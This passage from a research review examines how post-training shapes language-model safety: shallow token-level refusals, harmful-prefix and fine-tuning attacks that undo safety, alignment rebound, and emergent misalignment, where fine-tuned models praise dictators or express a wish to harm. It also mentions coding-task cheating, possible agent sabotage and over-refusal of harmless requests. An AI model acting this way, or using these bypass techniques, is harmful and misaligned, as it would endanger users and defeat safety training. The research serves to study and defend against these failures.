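These results concern what survives from SFT, not from pretraining. Liu and colleagues could not measure the base models' opinions because those models chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions, regardless of its content.

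Evidence from larger models also suggests that SFT is important. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compares the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both scored similarly on tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals, cheating on coding tasks and behaviour in ethical dilemmas. The researchers had not expected this and limit the claim to Gemini. Their comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. The follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, gives another reason for caution about crediting the SFT examples, because removing those that showed an unwanted trait often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model.

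In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They used a psychological model of politeness to estimate how the answers balanced honesty against kindness. They trained every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms, DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, but the starting model seemed to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the algorithm did. Both starting models had already been through their makers' instruction tuning, so the lasting difference could come from that tuning as well as from pretraining.

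### Convergence on one format

To connect preference or reward training to pretraining, researchers have to know what data the base model was trained on. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included sets of solved problems with recognisable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM are short computer programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 use a different style of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL on school arithmetic problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked which format the models used.

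RL nearly always made a model converge on one format, usually within the first pass through the problems. In one small model, RL amplified a less common format. The model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but RL moved it almost entirely to the TinyGSM style, which more often gave correct answers. RL also affected smaller details, making a model pretrained only on TinyGSM settle on a single kind of quotation mark in its programs.

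The ideal formula doesn't explain such complete convergence. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a very weak penalty (the usual setting was 0.001), the ideal model would keep the base model's correct answers in their original proportions and drop the wrong ones. If TinyGSM answers were correct three times as often as the others on every problem, their share would rise to about 58%, leaving 42% for OpenMathInstruct1. A real network can't pick out the correct answers so precisely, but it can easily learn to use the format that gives correct answers more often. If format were the only thing it could change, even a small difference in accuracy would outweigh such a weak penalty, and one format would take over.

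This loss of variety can make a model less likely to find a correct answer over many attempts. In a model pretrained on all three sets, RL raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts by about 5%, but pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell towards the end of training. A penalty ten times as strong preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, and single-attempt accuracy was about the same.

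RL sometimes strengthened the less accurate format, much as it sometimes strengthened a wrong move in chess. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new base model used the two code formats in about the same proportions as the old one, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. But this time RL converged on OpenMathInstruct1, and overall accuracy fell. A change in pretraining that barely affected the base models' choice of format thus led to opposite habits after the same RL. This is amplification by any measure, although it occurred in very small models and in a habit much simpler than a value.

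Model size also affected which format RL strengthened. A small model had converged on the TinyGSM format, but a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three datasets shifted to ordinary language. Ordinary language had been the larger model's least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM at the start. Neither a format's frequency in the base model nor its initial accuracy was enough to predict whether RL would strengthen it.

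The training method also mattered. Like PPO, GRPO converged on one format, though less steadily. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers to each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original base model on them. This method comes close to the ideal solution for a weak penalty. It produced only a mild shift towards one format and smaller gains in accuracy.

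## How deep do the changes made by fine-tuning go?

The KL penalty in preference training measures how much a model has changed over a whole answer, whether the change is spread throughout the answer or concentrated in a few tokens. If the change is mostly in the opening words, the rest of the answer may still follow the base model's tendencies. Ordinary tests would then overstate how much of those tendencies post-training has removed.

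### Measuring the change token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, each with about 7 billion parameters, with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests and had another model write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both versions of a model the request x and the answer up to a certain point, and calculated how much their predictions for the next token differed:

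KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

Here y₁ … yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer before position k. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a divergence from its base model of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later.

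Part of the decline may be unrelated to safety. Later tokens are easier to predict, and when both models give the obvious next word a high probability, their predictions differ little. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The count fell from 45 to 35 over the course of harmful answers, but also from 30 to 25 in harmless ones.

Tests of behaviour are better evidence that the changes are shallow. The Llama chat model began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues gave the base models similar openings and let them continue. The table shows how often the continuations were harmful.

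| Opening of the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening of a refusal more likely. Conversely, when an answer already had a harmful opening, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

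The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues after starting. Suppose a base model starts to comply with 70% of harmful requests and then continues 95% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate falls from about 67% to about 1%. The model is still as likely to continue a harmful answer once it starts, but it rarely starts one.

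### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues first tried teaching the Llama chat model to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text was the refusal alone. The rest of the time, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. They also trained the model on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

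The share of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when responses began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when they began with forty. It fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, on prompts that a program had optimised to draw out harmful answers. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The model's divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, but KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is for the better, so the behavioural results matter more.

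Their other remedy protects the opening tokens when someone fine-tunes the model again. Suppose the original chat model gave a training token probability p₀ and the model now gives it p. The new loss for that token is

(2/β) × ln(1 + (p₀/p)^β)

This multiplies the ordinary fine-tuning update by 2/(1 + (p/p₀)^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as p rises above p₀, faster when β is larger. If fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely, the multiplier is 0.02 when β is 2 but 0.89 when β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn a new task freely after the first five tokens.

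Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% with the ordinary loss, but only to 4.6% with the new one. Learning to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the new one, which produced summaries that were almost as good. In school mathematics, the Llama model reached 37.4% accuracy with the new loss, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary one. Protecting five tokens preserved much of the model's safety, which is further evidence that its safety depended on those tokens.

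### Why the changes are shallow

Qi and colleagues attribute shallowness to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so the reward rarely penalises how such an answer continues. Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the signal distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens.

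Bach and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the gradients, which set the size and direction of each weight update. They argue that early tokens produce strong gradients because they depend on little earlier text, while the gradients from later tokens weaken as they pass through a long context. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive updates from many terms of the loss. In this account, safety training is unfinished in the later parts of an answer.

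Bach and colleagues trained models on harmful answers with a penalty on the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most over the chat model. The rate of harmful answers after a bad start fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. This shows that training can change a model's behaviour at later positions in an answer, but not that weak gradients had left it unchanged before. Pretraining also poses a difficulty for the weak-gradient explanation, because it uses the same kind of loss on long documents and models still learn to predict late tokens very well.

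Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute shallowness to how predictable the later tokens are. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Formally, it holds when, after some position in a text, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, for an arbitrarily small ε.

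Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model little about tokens it already predicts confidently. The loss pushes on a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The push is 0.9 when p is 10% and 0.01 when p is 99%. The base model can predict most of a refusal once it has begun, so nearly all the learning happens in the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the later predictions is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. They extend the argument to many small training steps, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

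Real models assign a lower probability to the actual next token than the theorem assumes. In two Llama base models, this probability rose sharply after the opening of an answer, but only to around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C, which no longer implies that late updates are small. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, since a refusal can continue in many equally good wordings. That is reasonable, but it means the theorem explains the tendency without predicting its size.

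The two accounts make different predictions about tokens that come late but are surprising, such as the start of a refusal at token 100 of a harmful answer. Such a refusal should be hard to teach if position weakens the gradient, but easy if predictability does, because the model doesn't expect it. The recovery training by Qi and colleagues worked with only 256 examples, some of which switched to a refusal that late. This favours Lyu and colleagues' account, which is based on predictability, but the missing-data explanation fits the result equally well.

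Their account also implies that a good beginning isn't enough, because a model will tend to continue harmful text wherever it appears. To test this, they trained the Llama 2 chat model further in three ways and measured how often it kept producing harmful text after 50 tokens of it.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text at a random point in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
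| Recovery at the start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery at varied points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to recover at the start transfers poorly to other positions. But it still lowered the rate at those positions by 58 points, so it would be fairer to say that it transfers partly. Training on recovery at varied positions removed most of what was left.

A third account attributes shallowness to where the outcome is decided. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the token positions that determine whether the output is harmful and has no effect beyond them. For an ordinary refusal, those positions are the opening words. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment of the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies. The divergence caused by training was spread across the assessment,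 peaked near the decision and then faded. Position alone can't explain this pattern, which means that developers can move the point where safety training has most of its effect.

### Superficial alignment and toxic output

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, before these measurements were made. It holds that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects a style. Their main evidence was that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could make a base model follow instructions well.

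*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes the claim measurable by using the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. The program may contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt, and its length shows how much information the model still lacks. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to reach a strong score. Pretraining alone made high scores possible but could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

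This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that post-training mostly makes existing abilities easy to reach. The stronger claim, that only style changes, has less support. *EvoLM* (2025) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which performance kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that post-training may alter refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning, but that the evidence doesn't show knowledge and reasoning stay the same. The amount of information in a change is also a poor guide to its effect on dispositions, because an instruction to refuse everything would fit in a few bytes and change a model's conduct completely.

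In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO changed GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly the current text activates it. Some of these vectors made insults and obscenities more likely. DPO on 24,576 pairs of passages lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but it left the toxic vectors almost unchanged and trained the model to activate them less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they could restore the toxic output by reactivating the vectors.

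Later work has upheld only part of this. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Giving the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model their post-DPO activations reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, a little over half of which moved away from toxicity while the others moved towards it. The neurons' vectors again barely changed, so the original machinery was still there, but DPO had not worked mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons.

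If DPO generally works through small shifts relative to a direction that already represents toxicity, it could work better on a base model that represents toxicity more clearly. That would help explain why DPO corrected the models trained on 4chan posts so effectively, though nobody has tested this link.

### The method changes how a model refuses

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 420 test prompts.

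| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

In these results, whether post-training offset the difference between the base models clearly depended on the method. Gemma began 39 points worse than Qwen. SFT narrowed the gap to 24 points, but the odds ratio barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.6. SFT with reasoning nearly closed the gap, and ORPO reversed it. On another test, with 2,000 prompts, ORPO lowered Gemma's rate from 59.1% to 3.4% but Qwen's only from 51.2% to 18.8%. The base models differ in too many ways to tell which feature of pretraining was responsible for the difference.

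To see how the models refused, Nguyen and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in each layer as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. All three methods moved this direction away from the base model's. SFT and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but strengthened gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

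Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after SFT, but after the other two methods most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks, where the neurons are. In Qwen, most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks after all three methods. Nearly every model showed some effect from the first layer onwards, which they take as a sign that the concept of harm comes from pretraining.

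The comparison of methods isn't perfectly controlled. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set contained 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for SFT, and some of its effect may come from the data. Some component rankings also changed when the team resampled the prompts, and the study left out RL on a model's own answers. It does show that refusal can take quite different forms inside networks trained from the same base model. Every method had drawbacks. After ORPO, for instance, Gemma refused 31.6% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% after SFT with reasoning.

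### Masking and removal

Post-training masks a tendency if it makes a behaviour less frequent in the usual situations but leaves it just as likely in others. It removes the tendency if the behaviour becomes less frequent in both. A test that covers only the usual situations can't distinguish masking from removal, so two models can perform alike on it even though their underlying tendencies differ. Something similar happened in the experiment by Maini and colleagues, where differences from pretraining appeared only after further fine-tuning on mathematics.

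But fine-tuning that mostly changes the start of an answer can also change the underlying tendency. Llama 3.1's predictions late in harmful answers still differed from the base model's by 0.5, and some of that difference may be an improvement. Even a change limited to the opening refusal can be enough for a particular use, if nothing in that use gets past the refusal. Most of the evidence for shallow changes concerns refusals, which a model can settle in a few words. Flattery can enter an answer at any point, and an agent can sabotage a task hours after it begins, so there is no strong reason to expect changes in those dispositions to be concentrated in the first five tokens.

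Depth in tokens also differs from depth in the network. The Llama 2 chat model's safety was shallow in tokens but present throughout the layers. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, compared models trained with and without safety data. In every layer of the safety-trained models, the internal state produced by a harmful request was closer to the one produced by the same request followed by a refusal. Yet safety depended heavily on a small share of the units in each layer. Removing about 1.3% of the Llama 2 chat model's units raised its rate of harmful answers from 18% to 84%, but lowered its average score on ordinary tasks by only 1.3 points.

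Safety behavior that extends over more tokens is also not guaranteed to last. Qi and colleagues deepened a model's safety by teaching it to recover from bad starts to a response, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo it. Their protected loss kept safety in the first few tokens and made it last through the same kind of fine-tuning. However, this works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses the protected loss instead of an ordinary one.

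## Does further training return a model to its pretrained behaviour?

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data, even harmless data, often weakens its safety training. The model may only have lost some of what safety training taught it, or it may be returning to its pretrained behaviour. If post-training has removed a difference between two base models, that difference should reappear if the models return to their pretrained behaviour, but it may not if they only lose some of their safety training.

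### Models as springs

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. It has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it returns when fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

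The paper formally defines a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment training did, brings it back close to where it started. The procedure can be deliberate training on opposite examples, so this is a weaker property than the elasticity of a spring, which returns without help.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit. Better prediction therefore means better compression. Suppose that one model compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller set of new examples, with sizes n₁, n₂ and n₃. The ideal compressor gives each text its frequency in the combined data:

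p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the text's frequencies in the separate datasets. The theorem concerns how compression of the first two datasets changes as n₃ grows. Ji and colleagues conclude that it worsens for both, and roughly n₁/n₂ times as fast for the smaller dataset. Tice and colleagues trained their base models on 550 billion tokens. With 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the ratio would be about 140, so new examples would disturb the fine-tuned behaviour about 140 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches the weaker spring further.

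### What the theorem supports

The ratio in the theorem is right, but the two changes can't both be for the worse. Before the new examples arrive, the ideal compressor already fits the first two datasets combined as well as possible. A very small change in its predictions therefore leaves their combined loss almost unchanged, just as a small step at the bottom of a valley hardly changes one's height. If pretraining has 140 tokens for every token of alignment data, then

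140 × (change in pretraining loss) + (change in alignment loss) ≈ 0

New examples that raise the alignment loss by 0.14 must lower the pretraining loss by 0.001, but new examples can also lower the alignment loss and raise the pretraining loss. The published proof does not account for this because it drops a term from the pretraining calculation that is as large as the result. The proof also assumes that the pretraining data, the alignment data and the new examples are unrelated. Unrelated new examples would improve the compression of the alignment data, because they make the pretraining data slightly less dominant. Whether new examples undo alignment depends on their content, and the size of the effect depends on the sizes of the datasets.

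A more basic problem is that the theorem does not account for the order of training. It assumes the model fits all three datasets together, so the pretraining text continues to constrain it. In real fine-tuning, the model is trained only on the new examples, and its fit to both older datasets can get worse. Order does seem to matter in practice. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and co-workers in which safety fell more when task training came after safety training than before it. The ratio of 140 is also based on all the text in each stage, although only a little of the pretraining text is relevant to how an assistant should answer a harmful request.

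### Experiments on resistance and rebound

The case for alignment elasticity therefore rests on experiments. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, saving a version of each after a third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained each version on answers collected from the others. In all 27 comparisons, across three datasets, the loss was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier version's answers than the other way round. The largest gap was 0.227 against 0.323, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

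A model may reach a lower loss when trained towards an earlier version only because that version's answers are easier to predict. A version with less training may write simpler or more repetitive answers, and the loss on a set of answers can't fall below a floor set by how unpredictable they are. If the floor is 0.15 for the earlier version's answers and 0.20 for the later version's, training on the earlier set will give a lower loss even for a model that is equally far from both versions. Subtracting each floor from the loss would correct for this. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would also help, since resistance could not cause the same gap there.

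To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive examples were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other, and the negative examples were unfavourable reviews and unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive examples started the second step with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models coming close to their pretrained state. On film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative examples came first, and when DPO replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second step.

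Rebound grew with model size among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter model showed it too. Rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later versions lost their positive behaviour faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

The change of order between the models is the most interesting result, because if the negative examples only pushed every model in the same direction, the scores should move closer together without crossing. But the order may have changed because 10,000 favourable film reviews also teach a model how to write film reviews, so that it needs fewer unfavourable ones to learn to write those. The effects of size and pretraining also have other possible explanations. Larger models generally learn more from each example,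 and Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small models more sensitive to any change in their weights. The levelling off may just mean that the models had learned the negative behaviour the second step taught.

### Telling a return from forgetting

Forgetting is the simplest rival explanation. Fine-tuning does nothing to preserve behaviour that is missing from the new data. Refusals may be easy to overwrite because the model learned them late and from relatively few examples, and because much of the change from refusal training is in the first few tokens of an answer. Forgetting can also look like a return to pretrained behaviour, since a model that lost everything it learned in post-training would be a base model again.

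An experiment with two base models could test whether further training returns a model to its pretrained behaviour or just damages what post-training built. Suppose one model flatters users in 40% of conversations and the other in 10%, and post-training brings both down to 5%. Researchers then train both on the same neutral text, such as chemical data. If models return to their pretrained behaviour, the first model's rate should move towards 40% and the second's towards 10%. If the new training only causes damage, the changes should be unrelated to the models' original rates. Adding random noise to the post-trained weights, equal in size to the changes made by the new training, would show how much of the shift comes from damage of any kind.

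Two experiments from earlier sections come close to this test, but their results differ. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Maini and colleagues' models diverged according to their pretraining data, as they would if they were returning to their pretrained behaviour. Further training on harmless text barely changed the misalignment rates of Tice and colleagues' models, even though post-training had lowered one of those rates far enough for a large rebound to be possible.

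Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the rebound test in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that had first received brief instruction training on the Alpaca dataset. They trained some models on 8,192 safe answers and then 8,192 unsafe ones, and others on bad advice and then good advice. Behaviour quickly returned to its starting level whether the first stage had improved or worsened it, and however long that stage had lasted.

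But the models' predictions had not fully returned. Huang and colleagues stopped the second stage when a model's safety rate matched its starting rate, then measured how much probability it gave to the safe answers from the first stage. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the original model gave each token of those answers a typical probability of 25%. This rose to 32% after 128 steps of safety training and the reversal, and to 35% after 1,024 steps and the reversal. The probability stayed above the original value in every run they reported. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behaviour faster. Further training can therefore restore a model's original behaviour without removing all the effects of earlier training.

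Their explanation of rebound doesn't involve pretraining. Each step of supervised fine-tuning moves probability from the model's current answers to those in the training data, and takes most from the answers that are currently likeliest. In the simplest case, where each answer is one token, the resulting pull on the share of safe answers is proportional to

−s × Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) × Σbⱼ²

where s is the current share of safe answers, aᵢ is the share of each particular answer among the safe ones, and bⱼ is the same for the unsafe ones. Suppose s is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten wordings. If the model has a single fixed refusal, the pull is −0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its refusals are also spread over ten wordings, the pull is only −0.08. A narrow behaviour is easier to dislodge, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

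To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals that ranged from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. The models with narrower training lost their safety faster in a second stage of training, even when that stage used ordinary instructions from Alpaca instead of unsafe answers. Training on Alpaca resembles the neutral training needed to distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from forgetting. But the models had already trained on Alpaca at the start, so the second stage may have taught them their earlier behaviour again.

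### Which examples move a model back?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether individual training examples return a model to its pretrained behaviour. They measured the size of the gradient that each of 15,000 harmless instructions would produce. They then fine-tuned two chat models separately on 3,000 instructions with the largest gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients and 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows how often attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded, and how much the models' predictions differed from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model.

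| Model | Examples | Successful attacks | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

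Training on the examples with large gradients left both models further from the chat model and closer to the pretrained one. This is better evidence of a return than a drop in safety alone, because arbitrary damage would probably not bring a model closer to its pretrained state. But Bach and colleagues found that large gradients mostly came from questions with very short answers, which clashed with the chat models' wordy style. Pretrained models have not been trained to be wordy, so learning to answer briefly could make a chat model more like its pretrained version even if further training has no general tendency to restore pretrained behaviour.

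They also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. In part of Qwen's last layer, large gradients had a similarity of 0.119 to that direction, compared with 0.104 for medium ones. There was no difference in the middle layers. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

Choosing examples with medium gradients also reduced ordinary forgetting. When Qwen3 4B learned medical questions after school mathematics, its mathematics score fell by 32.5 points with normal training and by 2.5 points with the selected examples. If the same selection protects both safety and a recently learned skill, at least part of the loss of safety is probably forgetting.

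### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuned models behave much worse than a loss of refusals would explain. In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or expressed a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated topics. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for flawed code for a security course.

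Other teams have reproduced the main effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends it to incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

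The effect is less reliable in other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on either secure or insecure code. They counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment, which excludes any loss of alignment that training on code in general might cause. They found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both of their runs. It usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task.

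Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the misbehaviour is a return to the base model's behaviour. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. The base and misaligned versions gave similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous people, while the chat model gave it a much lower probability. In the deeper layers, the misaligned version's activations had also moved from the chat model's back towards the base model's, along the line between them.

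Both results have other explanations. A base model spreads its probability more widely than a chat model, so it may give many unusual answers a higher probability, harmful or not. Measuring movement along a single line shows that a model has lost something chat training added, but not how far it has moved in other directions. Giordani also found that insecure code and the educational version pushed the weights in opposing directions after he subtracted the average gradient. That subtraction puts two equally large groups on opposite sides of zero even if they differ only slightly. Nadaf compared the first training steps in another Qwen model without it, and found that both datasets pushed the model towards misaligned answers, with insecure code pushing only about 7% harder.

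A direct comparison of behaviour gives little support for a full return. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored pretrained and misaligned models on the same 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects. The average correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.3, so one model's scores explained only about 9% of the variation in the other's. Random variation between answers lowers the correlation, but it should be much higher if a model had returned to its pretrained behaviour.

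Base models can also become misaligned in this way, even though they have no post-training to lose. Two of the base models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed the effect in one run out of two, and Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Betley and co-workers that found it in a pretrained model. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more. This would be expected if the models were losing their earlier training, but those models also had more room to deteriorate.

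Another explanation is that narrow training selects a character the model can already imitate. Flawed code offered without a warning suggests a careless or malicious author, but the same code in a security course does not. Nadaf looked for such a character by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects.

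When Nadaf removed those directions throughout a narrow fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless directions to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, so the model could produce broad misbehaviour before it was trained on any of the bad examples.

The removal experiment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which makes its result less conclusive. Nadaf's model had also been through instruction tuning, so the directions may not come from pretraining. The contrast between the two code datasets did not reappear in the model's answers, which were misaligned 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

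Narrow training also teaches a model when to adopt the character. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and well-behaved answers looked aligned on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. A general return to pretrained behaviour would not depend on the prompt in this way.

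The idea that further training selects an existing character fits these results better than the idea that it returns the model to its pretrained behaviour. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures emergent misalignment separately from the loss of refusals, still describes the cause as contested. To test whether the characters come from pretraining, researchers could train base models that differ only in their pretraining data about AI on the same insecure code. If pretraining supplies the characters, those models should misbehave to different degrees or in different ways.

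## Does it matter when in training something is taught?

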